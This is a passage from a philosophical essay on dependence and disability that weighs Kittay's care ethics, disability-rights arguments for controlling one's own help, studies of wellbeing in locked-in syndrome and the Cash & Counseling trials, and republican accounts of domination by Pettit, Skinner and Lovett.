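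Some feminist critics suspect that care ethicists accept dependence too easily. Women did most of the caring while men held power over them, and followers of an ethic drawn from that work might learn to accept a low position. The critics ask whether it is what Nietzsche called a "slave morality". Kittay replies that people in a low position may have noticed something valuable that their superiors missed. She adds that some inequalities won't go away if we ignore them. A patient on an operating table is not the surgeon's equal in knowledge or power, and a morality designed only for equals offers the surgeon no guidance except to take over. Kittay would rather have a morality for unequals, based on cooperation and attention. This is a good reason to have such a morality, but it doesn't settle whether the weaker party is worse off for being weaker.

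Kittay holds that inevitable dependence is neither good nor bad in itself and can be an occasion for people to flourish. To support her more hopeful claims, she also needs a premise about what dependence makes possible.

### Dependence and isolation

The psychologist Carol Gilligan, whose work on moral development helped to start care ethics, asked high-school girls to define dependence. Some contrasted it with independence and others with isolation. Kittay uses this contrast to argue that people who think only of independence will overlook what is good about needing someone. Dependence, she writes, "saves us from isolation" and provides the connections that make life worthwhile. Her argument rests on this premise, because if it is true, taking dependence away from people would deprive them of something they have good reason to want.

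Her example is the comedian Richard Pryor, who had multiple sclerosis. He told an interviewer in 2000 that the disease was the best thing that ever happened to him. Before it, he had felt that he could trust nobody. Once he couldn't cross a room without someone's help, he had to learn to trust, and he was glad of it. But Pryor's helpers deserve some of the credit, because if they had let him fall, he would have learned not to trust people. Plenty of people also learn to trust without such an illness, so his illness was one way to gain something that others gain with less hardship.

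Practical dependence and isolation can also go together. An agency might send the adult with the physical impairment a different assistant every morning, each one competent and in a hurry. She would depend on these assistants to get to work, but their help would not make her less lonely. Two friends who each have a job, a car and a working oven may be very close, although neither needs the other's practical help.

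The friends do need each other's company, though. It matters to each of them, only the other can supply it, and the other can withhold it, so their need meets all three parts of the definition of dependence. Anyone who loves a particular person depends on that person for a good that nobody else can provide, so a life without dependence would have no love in it. Dependence seems to be part of the valuable thing here, whereas in Pryor's case it was a means to it. That difference matters because a list of benefits can't show that dependence is harmless in itself. G. E. Moore thought that some things have value only as parts of a larger whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) illustrates this with sight, which may be worth little alone but contributes to the value of seeing a beautiful sunset. Needing a friend could contribute to the value of a friendship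 in the same way.

This is the most persuasive version of the connection premise, but it covers less than Kittay wants. It shows that depending on people for affection isn't a harm to be removed, but it doesn't show the same about depending on them for breakfast and a wash. In some lives the two kinds of dependence are hard to separate. An infant comes to love the people who feed and bathe it, and much of Sesha's contact with other people presumably comes with their help. Kittay asks whether it isn't better for affection to turn unpleasant intimate tasks into times of trust. For an infant it surely is, but an adult may prefer an assistant who is good at the job and choose her friends elsewhere.

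Kittay acknowledges that a carer's control over the small details of someone's life is an intrusion that can be oppressive. Her use of "domination", which Symmes Avendaño adopts, allows for that danger in any caring relation. Her case therefore rests on the claim that dependence need not make a life worse, and may bring something good, when helpers are attentive and the person can take up what they offer. One way to assess this claim is to ask people who depend heavily on others how their lives are going.

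### What very dependent people report

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outside observers would have expected them to live badly. People who rated their lives well and people who rated them poorly said similar things mattered: a balance of body, mind and spirit, and harmonious relationships with those around them. Kittay would have predicted the emphasis on relationships. But semi-structured interviews are better for learning why people answer as they do than for estimating how many would give each answer, and a little under half of this group did not rate their quality of life as good or excellent.

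Locked-in syndrome is a more severe test. It usually follows a brainstem stroke and leaves a person conscious and able to think but paralysed and unable to speak. Many people with the condition communicate at first only by blinking or moving their eyes up and down, and nearly all continue to depend on others for daily activities. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) wrote to 168 members of the French patients' association. They received 91 replies (54%) and excluded 26 that had missing answers, leaving 65 people, who had been locked in for a median of eight years.

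The researchers asked each person to rate their present life on a scale from −5, the worst period of their whole life, to +5, the best period they could remember from before the stroke. Forty-seven people (72%) gave a rating of zero or above, and the researchers counted them as happy. The median rating was +3 in this group and −4 among the other 18 people. So most of the happy group rated their present lives much closer to their best memories than to their worst, and hardly anyone seems to have been in between.

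These figures are uncertain because many members didn't reply or left out the ratings. The researchers suspected that the people who didn't reply included those with the worst lives, and the people who replied without giving ratings had more pain and less education than the rest. The true share of happy members could be anywhere from 28%, if everyone outside the final 65 was unhappy, to 89%, if they were all happy, though both extremes are very unlikely. Members of a patients' association may also be more settled and better connected than other patients.

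Dependence itself may have affected the answers. Respondents needed a helper, often their caregiver, to record what they communicated. Bruno and colleagues told helpers not to influence the replies, but it must still be difficult to tell the person who feeds you that you are miserable. Rousseau's worry about flattery therefore applies to the survey answers as well as to the respondents' lives.

Some of the other answers are hard to reconcile with the ratings. Only 21% of respondents spent most of the day on activities they considered important, though 82% were comfortable with their personal relationships. Only half of the happy group wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. Bruno and colleagues admit that this complicates the group's claim to be happy. It doesn't refute that claim, since a person can enjoy life and still fear surviving with further damage. Four of the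 59 people who answered a question about euthanasia said they wanted it.

In *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (2015), Marie-Christine Rousseau, Karine Baumstarck and colleagues used the same scale and recruited through the same association, so the two groups of respondents probably overlap. They sent out 197 questionnaires in 2007 and got 67 back. Six years later they wrote to those 67 people, and 39 replied. Only 30 people rated their lives both times. Of these, 11 gave a higher rating the second time, 10 the same and nine a lower one. People whose physical condition had worsened did not rate their lives significantly lower than the others, though with so few people the study could easily have missed a real difference.

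A review of 13 studies from eight countries supports the French findings. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) found that most of the studies reported reasonable wellbeing, defined as scores close to or better than a reference score or a comparison group. Carers and health professionals seemed to rate patients' lives lower than the patients did. But between 27% and 68% of patients, depending on the study, had thought about suicide or euthanasia. Taken together, the French findings and this review are strong evidence that extreme dependence doesn't always ruin a life, though they don't show that it leaves life as good as it was.

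### Adaptation

Perhaps people who depend on others report good lives only because they have learned to expect less. Jon Elster illustrated what philosophers now call an adaptive preference with Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach must be sour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several ways that newly disabled people adapt: they acquire new skills, take up different goals or compare themselves with different people, and get used to what was once unpleasant. A new skill improves a life on almost any theory of wellbeing. The other changes make people feel better, but whether they also make people better off depends on what wellbeing is. If it consists in pleasant experience or satisfied desires, adapting removes some of the harm, but if it includes goods such as achievement, which a person can lack without minding, adapting might hide a loss.

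The objection can be pushed too far. Elizabeth Barnes, who has written the most discussed defence of the idea that physical disability is a "mere difference", points out that we can call a preference distorted only if we already have grounds to think the person's situation is bad. Anyone who dismisses disabled people's reports on the grounds that disability is obviously bad has assumed the answer. The encyclopedia entry adds that people also adapt to emigration, marriage and children, and no one treats their reports as worthless because of it. The scale in the French surveys also gives some protection against the objection, because respondents compare the present with their own past and so can't call it good merely because other patients are doing worse.

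Some reports don't rest on feelings. The encyclopedia quotes Connie Panzarino, who at 42 was mostly paralysed and needed her assistants to reposition her every 20 minutes. She ran a psychotherapy practice, owned her home, served on boards, travelled, made art with her mouth and took a blender to restaurants so that she could eat lobster with her friends. One can doubt whether a person is as happy as she says, since she may have lowered her expectations, but it is much harder to explain away a psychotherapy practice in this way. Panzarino's life shows that heavy dependence is compatible with achievement, friendship and work as well as with contentment, although it doesn't show how common such lives are, and most people have fewer talents.

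### What happens to wellbeing when people become disabled

Surveys that follow people over time are less encouraging than the studies of locked-in patients. *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability* used a British survey in which 9,543 people developed a long-standing illness or disability. Their life satisfaction fell sharply at onset and then partly recovered. In *Life satisfaction 18 months and 10 years following spinal cord injury*, a New Zealand study, 67% of participants were satisfied with their lives after 18 months and 78% after ten years. By then, the number of participants had fallen from 103 to 63, which may have inflated the later figure. Even so, 22% were dissatisfied at ten years, compared with 10% before their injuries.

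The philosopher Avram Hiller summarises his review of many studies of disability and wellbeing in *How Disability Affects Well-being* (2025), on the Blog of the APA. Disabled people typically have good lives, but their wellbeing is lower on average than that of non-disabled people, and prejudice and barriers explain only part of the gap. Adults born with cerebral palsy or spina bifida do about as well as adults without disabilities, although young people with these conditions do worse than their peers. This fits the idea that much of the harm lies in losing abilities and habits one has built a life around, which people disabled from birth have not experienced. Hiller warns, however, that not every congenital disability follows this pattern.

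Disability and dependence are different things, so neither the averages nor the good lives are direct evidence about dependence. A deaf accountant may need no more help than her colleagues. Someone with rheumatoid arthritis may be miserable chiefly because of pain and poor sleep, which Hiller identifies as major causes of low wellbeing in that condition, multiple sclerosis and spinal cord injury. Even a perfect assistant wouldn't cure the pain, which would be just as bad for someone who needed no help. To learn about dependence, researchers would have to compare people who have the same condition but need different amounts of help, which is difficult because those who need the most help are usually the most ill.

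In two studies of older people, the link between help and well-being depends on who is being compared. *Social Well-Being and Quality of Life Among Older Adults in Latvia* found that people who had received help in the past year, 12.6% of the sample, reported less control, pleasure and self-realisation than people who had not. The researchers had no measure of physical or mental health in their models, and they warn that the helped group may have been in poorer health. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Well-Being in Daily Life*, studied only people who were already disabled, 509 Chinese adults aged 60 and over, and found that those with more support from family and friends were more satisfied with their lives. This comparison comes closer to holding need fixed. It still can't settle whether receiving help is good or bad for people, because cheerful people may attract more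 support, and because it compares disabled people who have more help with those who have less, not with people who need none.

McGiffin, Galatzer-Levy and Bonanno (2019) found that most people who become disabled in later life cope without much depression, and that those with more money and education were much more likely to be in this group. According to *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, the researcher Tom Koch doubts that there was ever a paradox to explain, because we should expect a disabled person with friends, enough money and ways of coping to be doing reasonably well. His view is close to Kittay's, since it makes the outcome depend largely on the support around the person.

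Kittay says less about a factor that comes up repeatedly, people's sense of control over their own lives. *The Disability Paradox?* (Van Loon, Depla and colleagues, 2023) used a long-running Dutch study of 2,545 older people to see whose wellbeing held up when their bodies declined, and a sense of control was the most consistent predictor. The share of people whose wellbeing held up depended on the measure. It was about three-quarters of both men and women for depressed mood, but only 26% of men and 17% of women for positive feeling. For life satisfaction it was 14% of men and 83% of women, so no single percentage can sum up how well people adapt.

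Communication may matter to locked-in people for the same reason. In the first French survey, those who had recovered some speech were more likely to be happy. In the second, people who relied on a yes-or-no code gave lower ratings than those with other ways to communicate, although the difference was no longer significant once Marie-Christine Rousseau and colleagues adjusted for other factors. Someone who can say only yes or no can accept or refuse a helper's suggestions, but has to wait for the helper to think of the right question.

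## The disability-rights case that the harm is lack of control over help

In the 1970s, disabled activists in the United States argued that lacking control over help does more to spoil a dependent life than needing help does. Someone who has to wait for a helper to ask the right question, for example, gets help without deciding what it will be. Judy Heumann, a founder of the independent living movement, defined independence as being able to make one's own decisions. She said it "does not mean doing things physically alone" and called it a "mind process" that doesn't require a normal body. Kittay quotes this definition and then disputes it.

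By this standard, the adult who needs an assistant to help her dress is independent if she decides when to get up, what to wear and who helps her. A man in a residential home who can dress himself, but has to eat supper at five because the kitchen staff leave at six, is less independent than she is. If Heumann is right, a dependent person's complaint should disappear once she controls the help, even if she still needs as much of it.

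### How help can create dependence

The British sociologist Michael Oliver went further. Kittay quotes his 1989 claim that "economic, political, and social forces", rather than the limits of their bodies, make disabled people dependent. He was applying the social model of disability, which holds that people have impairments but society disables them by how it builds and organises things. The British Council of Organisations of Disabled People made a similar complaint about public services. It said the idea that disabled people need to be "looked after" had turned many of them into passive recipients of professional attention, which was good for professionals' careers but bad for disabled people and public spending.

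Much of this is plausible on the three-part definition of dependence. A man who uses a wheelchair and works in a building with steps depends on colleagues to carry him in, and a ramp would end that dependence. If a council pays for help from only one agency, its clients can't easily replace the agency and so depend on it more than they have to. But changing a building doesn't remove a person's need for help with washing. Oliver's view is false of infants and of Kittay's daughter Sesha if it is meant to cover all dependence. Later writers in his tradition, including Tom Shakespeare, accepted that some need for help comes from the body.

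Institutions may also make people less able. *The distinctiveness of human aging II*, a paper on how social arrangements shape ageing, cites studies in which nursing-home life made residents more dependent and shortened their lives. Observers may then blame old age for a decline that the home caused. The paper also describes a study in which residents had fewer health crises after staff made the home's layout and routine more like those of an ordinary house. But people usually enter nursing homes because they are already declining, so it is hard to tell how much of their later decline the home causes. The evidence from the more homelike arrangement is also weak, since other things may have changed at the same time.

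### The price of good treatment

The American philosopher Anita Silvers wrote in 1995 that the structure of helping relationships "invites the marginalization of whoever is consigned to the position of dependence". She argued that people must profess incompetence to qualify for help, and that once they receive it, "submissiveness remains the price of good treatment". For example, a woman who can dress herself on good days has a reason not to tell the official who decides how many hours of help she gets. Other people may then think she is less capable than she is.

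Rousseau also thought that needing help makes people servile, but a secure contract with the assistant resolves most of that complaint. Silvers's version is harder to resolve because a public service has to find out whether people need help before paying for it, so even a generous service gives them a reason to appear less capable. Letting them direct the help after they qualify doesn't remove that reason, so Heumann's remedy deals with the submissiveness Silvers describes better than with the display of incompetence.

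The British writer Jenny Morris wrote in 1997, "One cannot, therefore, have care and empowerment." She argued that people assume anyone who needs caring for is unable to exercise choice. Many activists prefer the word "assistance" for this reason, and Kittay says they see it as a sort of prosthesis that permits a person to be independent.

### People who can't direct their helpers

Kittay credits the movement with achievements, above all the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, but objects that an ideal of choice leaves out people whose severe intellectual disabilities make choosing difficult or impossible. If a dignified life requires independence and independence means making decisions, Sesha can't have a dignified life. Silvers's argument has a similar problem. She wrote that a dependent stance is to a person's advantage "only if genuine", meaning that the person really is incompetent.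 This frees capable disabled people from the stigma of dependence but leaves it on those who aren't capable.

The movement can drop the claim about dignity without losing its main point, which is that people are harmed when others take away decisions they are able to make. It can add that the ability to decide depends partly on the help a person gets. In 2001 Morris described a young man who had attended a residential school since he was four. His parents, teachers and care staff said he had no way of indicating yes or no, and Morris saw no sign that he interacted with anyone. After he left the school and moved back in with his parents, she visited his day centre and found him taking an active part in relationships with staff and other young people. Morris credited a relationship in which people started from his right to communicate and looked for ways to make it possible. She put "care"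 in quotation marks when she described this relationship, but she no longer thought that care and empowerment were incompatible.

A single case is a good reason to be slow to conclude that someone has no preferences to express, though it can't show how many other people have abilities their helpers have missed. People who can't give instructions can often still object, a capacity the sociologist Myriam Winance calls "recalcitrance". Even an infant can turn away from a spoon, and an attentive helper will stop. This gives a person some control over being fed, but none over where to live or whom to hire.

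Somebody else has to make those larger decisions, and a mother who chooses her daughter's assistant gives the daughter no more control than an agency would. If the mother chooses better, it is because she knows her daughter or cares more about her. The philosopher Laura Back argues that people trying to understand the interests of someone who can't express them should draw on as many sources as possible, not just the main carer. This is good advice, but it improves the judgement of the people deciding without giving the person they decide for any more control. Kittay's objection therefore succeeds in a limited form. A helper who neglects someone like Sesha harms her, and a lack of control can't fully explain that harm, because Sesha could never have directed the helper.

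### The assistant's side

Kittay also fears that the people who do the washing, dressing and toileting become "mere instruments" of someone else's independence, so that relieving the oppression of disabled people creates a new oppression of care workers. She quotes Annette Baier, who called these workers the "moral proletariat". Kittay would prefer the worker and the disabled person to acknowledge that they are in a genuine relationship, in which the worker gets fair pay and recognition.

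Most employees carry out other people's decisions, however, and few people think this is wrong when the employees are well paid, can refuse dangerous work and are free to leave. An assistant employed by an agency also takes orders, perhaps from a manager who has never met the client she is dressing. Heumann's definition doesn't require the assistant to give up these protections, so the movement can support good pay and conditions without contradicting itself.

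Decisions that affect both people's bodies are harder. Suppose lifting the woman hurts the assistant's back, and the assistant wants to use a hoist that the woman finds humiliating. The woman should decide what happens to her own body, but she doesn't have that authority over the assistant's. They need a way to decide that takes both of them into account, and the principle that people should control the help they receive doesn't supply one.

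### Van der Weele's four cases

The philosopher Simon van der Weele suggested in 2021 that these writers disagree partly because they have different people in mind. Those who think of an infant see a dependence that everyone experiences and most people outgrow, and care seems the obvious response. Silvers and Oliver think of a physically disabled adult who could run her own life if other people stopped taking it over, so they see care as a cause of the problem. Kittay thinks of a person with a profound intellectual disability, whose dependence is complete and permanent. She therefore asks who will provide the care and who will support the carers.

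Van der Weele takes his last case, the refugee, from the philosopher Judith Butler. A refugee depends on governments and institutions run by people she may never meet, and the same institutions can shelter or harm her. Butler calls such dependence "unbearable", although nobody can live without it. She is therefore more ambivalent about care than Kittay and doesn't think the fact of dependence leads to an ethics of care.

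Each case brings out some features of dependence and hides others. The infant, for example, makes dependence look temporary, and people seldom object to a parent having more power than a baby. Van der Weele adds that a writer's theory can also influence the choice of case, because a writer who distrusts care has a reason to choose one in which care looks oppressive. Van der Weele would like writers to test their theories on one another's cases, and cites Morris as someone who changed her mind by doing so.

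His diagnosis resolves much of the dispute about where dependence comes from. Oliver can be right about the man outside a building with steps while Kittay is right about Sesha, and Kittay has distinguished inevitable from socially created dependence since *Love's Labor*. His diagnosis does less to settle how people should help and be helped. Heumann and Kittay would still disagree if both were talking about the adult who needs an assistant to dress. Heumann would call her independent as long as she made the decisions, while Kittay would want her to acknowledge that she depends on the assistant and would hope that the two came to trust each other.

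Morris's change of mind also fits the diagnosis less neatly than van der Weele suggests. She did move from one kind of case to another, but the young man's life improved when people helped him to communicate and so gave him more say over it, as we would expect from her earlier emphasis on choice. She learned from his case that care could provide control, but had no reason to conclude that control mattered less.

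### Giving disabled people the budget

Silvers and Heumann both make causal claims, which researchers can test by giving people more control over help without changing their need for it. Arkansas, Florida and New Jersey began such a test between 1998 and 2000. *Cash & Counseling* (Brown, Carlson and colleagues, 2007) reports on about 6,600 people who qualified for help at home through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. Researchers offered a randomly chosen half a monthly allowance to spend on workers they chose and on other care-related goods and services. Counsellors helped them plan their spending, and a bookkeeping service handled payments. The other half continued to rely on home care agencies. The median allowance was $313 a month in Arkansas, $829 for adults in Florida and $1,097 in New Jersey.

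Interviewers telephoned both groups nine months later. The figures below, from *Effect of Consumer Direction on Adults' Personal Care and Well-Being* (Carlson, Dale and colleagues, 2005), show the percentage of adults who were very satisfied. The figures for paid care include only people who were receiving paid care.

| | Very satisfied with paid personal care: offered allowance | Agency services | Very satisfied with life: offered allowance | Agency services |
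|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Arkansas, younger adults | 95.9% | 75.7% | 43.4% | 22.9% |
| Arkansas, older adults | 84.6% | 75.7% | 55.5% | 37.0% |
| New Jersey, younger adults | 82.8% | 69.6% | 37.5% | 21.0% |
| New Jersey, older adults | 79.9% | 60.0% | 47.1% | 25.3% |
| Florida, younger adults | 92.0% | 65.4% | 63.5% | 50.2% |
| Florida, older adults | 73.5% | 69.1% | 35.9% | 27.9% |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in older Floridians' satisfaction with paid care. Brown and colleagues also found that people offered the allowance were much more likely to have their needs met. No group offered the allowance did worse on any of 11 measures of care-related health problems, though critics had feared that untrained workers would endanger frail people. In about a third of the 77 comparisons, the allowance group had significantly fewer problems. For example,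 17.5% of older people offered the allowance in New Jersey had new or worsening contractures (tightened muscles or joints that are hard to move), compared with 27.1% of those using agencies.

Only 42% of the older Floridians offered an allowance received one during the first year, and theirs was the only group that showed no clear gain in satisfaction with care. We would expect this if receiving the allowance produced the gains in the other groups, although older Floridians did become somewhat more satisfied with life.

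The trials changed more than people's control over their help. Among younger adults in Arkansas, 94.5% of those offered the allowance were receiving paid help after nine months, compared with 67.8% of the others, largely because agencies were short of workers. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from having paid help at all. However, people with the allowance received less unpaid help, and their total hours of help were about the same as the other group's or slightly lower. Brown and colleagues still found better results for the allowance group after adjusting for how much of their planned benefit people received, so more generous provision is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

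Disappointment may explain some of the difference. Everyone had volunteered for a chance to manage an allowance, and Brown and colleagues thank the people who missed out for completing the interviews although many were "terribly disappointed". Those people may have rated their care, and perhaps their lives, more harshly as a result. Disappointment is a less plausible explanation for their higher rate of contractures, though the health results also came from interviews. The gains in satisfaction are so large and appear in so many groups that control over the budget probably helped people considerably, even if the true effect is smaller than the table shows.

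### Choosing help and getting better help

More than two-thirds of the workers whom people hired with the allowance had previously cared for them without pay, and most were relatives. A woman might be happier because her daughter washes her, no matter who arranged it. Control would then be valuable mainly because it lets people get help that suits them. But suppose an agency had guessed correctly and sent the daughter at the right time without asking the woman. On Heumann's view, she would still have a complaint, because nobody had let her decide. We can't tell from the trials whether she would, since people with an allowance gained both the power to choose and the help they chose.

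Some people don't want to manage their own help. Only 6% to 10% of eligible adults enrolled, and more than 30% of adult participants in each state left within a year. Those who chose to leave often did so because they could not find or replace a worker. Someone who would rather have an agency handle hiring and tax forms may be better off without an allowance. The results support offering people control more than requiring them to use it.

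They also bear on Kittay's concern about people who find choosing difficult. Participants could appoint a relative or friend to manage the allowance. Nearly all the younger adults in Florida had developmental disabilities, and they were among those who benefited. But because the programme emphasised control and empowerment, Florida's counsellors were unsure how much help to give with spending plans. They thought that people who needed extensive help to make a plan probably couldn't manage their own care, so they didn't give them all the help they needed. The ideal of choice excluded some people, much as Kittay feared. Arkansas avoided much of this by requiring counsellors to have a plan ready within 45 days, and 89% of its younger adults received an allowance.

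The results for workers are more reassuring than Kittay's worry about instruments would suggest. Workers hired directly earned about as much as agency workers, were more satisfied with their pay and had similar levels of physical strain. They reported more emotional strain and felt less appreciated by the recipient's family and friends, but this was true only of relatives, many of whom felt constantly on call. Unrelated workers reported about as much emotional strain as agency workers, so the extra strain seems to have come from family ties rather than from being directed by the disabled person.

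The allowance raised public costs. In the first year, spending on the services it replaced ranged from about the same as the agency group's, for older people in Florida, to double in Arkansas. Spending rose in Arkansas and New Jersey mainly because the allowance paid for approved help that agencies had not supplied. Savings on other services offset part of the increase, but in the second year total Medicaid spending on adults was still about 12% higher in Florida and New Jersey. It was 5% higher in Arkansas, a difference that was not statistically significant.

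Everyone in the trials needed help throughout, so comparing the groups can show the value of control but not whether dependence is itself harmful. Among younger adults in Arkansas who were offered an allowance, 57% were still not very satisfied with their lives. Needing help might explain some of this, but so might pain or poverty, and the trials can't separate these causes.

The participants' lives improved even though their need for help did not fall. The allowance also made it easier to replace a helper, so someone who thinks dependence is harmful in itself could argue, with some force, that the trials worked by reducing dependence. But that argument is about dependence on a particular provider rather than the need for help.

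### Control in nursing homes

Psychologists had tested smaller increases in control much earlier. *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (Langer and Rodin, 1976) describes an experiment in a Connecticut nursing home. The administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves, gave them choices and offered them each a plant to look after. The administrator told residents on another floor that the staff were responsible for them, and the staff looked after the plants. The residents given more responsibility became more alert, more active and happier than the others.

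This famous experiment provides only weak evidence. It involved 91 residents, but *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, an entry in the World Database of Happiness, lists only 45 respondents. The researchers chose two similar floors and randomly assigned each a different treatment, so any other difference between the floors, such as a kinder nurse on one of them, could have produced the result. A plant also gives a person something to care for, which is different from controlling the help one receives.

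A follow-up 18 months later reported fewer deaths among the residents who had been given more responsibility. In *Hotels and houseplants*, Mike Hall points to a correction that few later writers cite. It lowered the z-score for the difference in deaths from 3.14 to 1.73. By the usual calculation, a difference at least that large would occur about 8% of the time if the treatment had no effect. Hall goes too far in concluding that there was no effect on mortality, since a small study can easily miss a real one. But the experiment gives little reason to believe that choice and a houseplant prolonged anyone's life. A later experiment with a similar design, *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, had only 14 residents in each group, too few to remove the doubt.

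Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences*, reviewed 30 reports covering 2,668 people in residential care. Residents who felt more autonomous tended to have better wellbeing, with a correlation of 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Those who felt controlled tended to have worse wellbeing, with a correlation of −0.16. The evidence is mostly correlational, and healthier residents may simply have more opportunities to choose. The reviewers found only two randomised trials. One reduced residents' anxiety and the other increased their physical activity.

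Bradshaw and colleagues also discuss "autonomous reliance", the willing acceptance of help. They cite evidence that residents who feel supported in making their own choices are more willing to rely on staff. If so, choice can make dependence easier to accept, contrary to Morris's early view that care and empowerment exclude each other. But more control may not always help. *Awareness of Age-Related Change as a Behavioral Determinant of Survival Time* found that a sense of personal control did not predict how long very old people survived, and suggested that accepting their limits may be better for people near the end of life.

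An experiment by the psychologist Richard Schulz, published in 1976, raises a different doubt about control. Some retirement-home residents chose when visitors came and how long they stayed. A second group had no choice but knew when to expect visits, a third received visits at random, and a fourth received none. The systematic review *Interventions targeting social isolation in older people* reports that after two months, the residents who controlled the visits were happier, more hopeful and more active than those with random visits or none. But residents who only had advance notice did just as well. The review rates the study at high risk of bias, and the groups were small, so it could have missed a modest advantage from control. Even so, much of the benefit that people attribute to deciding when someone will come may come from knowing when to expect them. A reliable assistant could provide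 that predictability to someone like Sesha, who can't give instructions.

Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up the residents and reported in 1978 that the two groups that had benefited declined sharply after the visits ended, while the other two stayed fairly stable. With so few residents, a handful of illnesses could have produced this pattern, and those who declined may have missed visitors they had come to count on. But the group with random visits had also lost its visitors, so losing company can't easily explain the difference. The researchers had always decided whether the visits would continue, even for the residents who controlled the timing and length of each one.

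## The republican case that the harm is another's unchecked power

A person can control the help she receives but have that control only because someone else allows it, as the residents in Schulz's experiment did. Similarly, the adult who needs an assistant to dress might hire one with money from a council that could withdraw it without giving a reason. She would decide how her mornings go, but only with the council's permission. Republicans hold that the council's power to withdraw the money makes her less free, even if the council never does so.

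Pettit traces the idea to ancient Rome, where a slave depended on the will of a master and a free person did not. He calls the free person's condition "independency". The historian Quentin Skinner, in *Liberty as Independence* (2025), prefers the more familiar "independence". He argues that until the late eighteenth century, English-speaking writers widely agreed that being free meant not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power. By the early nineteenth century, most thought a person was free as long as nobody restrained or threatened them. Skinner attributes the change to panic about democracy after the American and French revolutions.

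### Unfree under a kind master

For Pettit, someone interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The council could remove the woman's option of hiring her sister by refusing to pay relatives. It could replace the option by attaching a penalty, such as a smaller budget, or misrepresent it by telling her falsely that the law forbids it. On Pettit's account, the council dominates her even if it does none of these things, as long as it has the power to interfere more or less at will.

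Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking for or against the government, but who lets her say what she likes at election time. Pettit holds that the employer's will is still ultimately in charge, so the worker has latitude but not liberty. Skinner similarly argues that people who live under a master act with the master's permission, and so on the master's will as well as their own, "whether that permission is silently or explicitly granted".

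The traditional word for such power is "arbitrary", which Pettit uses to mean unchecked, so even a master who always acts wisely and kindly has arbitrary power. In his early work, he called power arbitrary if it didn't have to track the interests of the people it affected. Skinner notes that the older writers never made that distinction.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* supports the republican view with the example of a slave who gradually learns to read his master's moods and please him, and so suffers less and less interference. If freedom were the absence of interference, the slave would become freer as he got better at pleasing his master, which is hard to believe. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

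Skinner recounts how critics of the eighteenth-century radical Richard Price replied that he confused being unfree with merely lacking security for the freedom one has. On this view, a slave with a kind master has some freedom but could lose it tomorrow, so we can describe his complaint as one about risk. Pettit answers that a person has reason to worry about how likely interference is and a separate reason to worry about being in someone's power, and that the second reason remains however unlikely interference is.

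We can separate the two worries by imagining two women with the same small chance of losing their care budgets next year, one through a computer fault and the other because a councillor could cancel hers on a whim. Only the second woman has a reason to try to please the councillor. This supports Pettit, since people who face equal risks can still be in different positions. But her reason is that pleasing the councillor might lower her risk, so the two worries are harder to separate in practice than in theory.

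Slavery is also a poor case for isolating what is wrong with unchecked power, because so much else is wrong with it. In *Liberty, Slavery and Dependency*, a review of Skinner's book, Laborde (2025) writes that treating dependency as the chief evil of slavery drastically underestimates its horrors. Owners could buy, sell and kill enslaved people and break up their families. The employer who allows free speech at election time is a better example because little else is wrong in that case. The republican complaint is weaker there but still plausible.

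### Looking others in the eye

Not every power to interfere matters much. A colleague who can take the window seat whenever he likes has some power over where others sit, but he isn't their master. Pettit therefore concentrates on the basic liberties, the choices that matter for flourishing in a given society, such as managing one's own affairs, moving house, associating with others and making contracts. A free person enjoys these as securely as everyone else does, and securely enough to pass what he calls the eyeball test. To pass, people must be able to look others in the eye without good reason to fear them or defer to them because of their power to interfere.

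The test concerns whether people have reason to be afraid, not whether they feel afraid. A timid citizen with secure rights passes even if officials frighten her, while a slave fails even if he is defiant and fears nobody. The test does not require complete protection. Pettit allows that some penalties are too trivial to matter, and that social norms or the prospect of being shunned may restrain the powerful without help from the law.

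The woman who needs help to dress passes the test if she has no reason to be careful around the people who provide it. If the council can cut her budget only under published rules and she can appeal to an independent tribunal, she can be frank with the councillor even though she still needs help every day.

### Lovett's definition

Under Frank Lovett's definition in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), people suffer domination to the extent that they depend on a social relationship in which someone else wields arbitrary power over them. Dependence, power and arbitrariness are separate conditions, and domination requires all three.

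According to Cotton's *Lovett's Conception of Non-Domination and Its Implications for Distributive Justice*, Lovett measures dependence by how much a person would lose by leaving. An independently wealthy employee may work for a tyrant without being dominated, because she could easily do without the job. On Lovett's 2010 account, domination also ends if an employee needs her job but her employer loses its greater power, as might happen if she belonged to a union that could shut the firm as easily as the firm could ruin her. Finally, a contract and workplace regulations can leave her need and the employer's greater power in place but remove the arbitrariness, by settling what the employer may ask of her and on what grounds it may dismiss her.

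The divisions are less neat than this suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination notes that power and the cost of leaving may not be separate conditions, since one person may have power over another by controlling something the other can't get elsewhere. The sociologist Richard Emerson similarly equated one side's power with the other side's dependence. Lovett has also stopped requiring unequal power, because of an example by Andreas Schmidt in which two equally skilled gunslingers can each kill the other. MacRae thinks this was a mistake and that an adequate theory needs inequality. If he is right, the gunslingers depend on each other's arbitrary will, but neither dominates the other.

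Republicans also disagree about what stops power from being arbitrary. Lovett mostly holds that power is not arbitrary when effective rules that everyone knows reliably constrain it. Pettit holds that the people subject to the power must share control of it. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. When she pleads for a drink, Bob refuses, but his power over her is not arbitrary because he is following her instructions.

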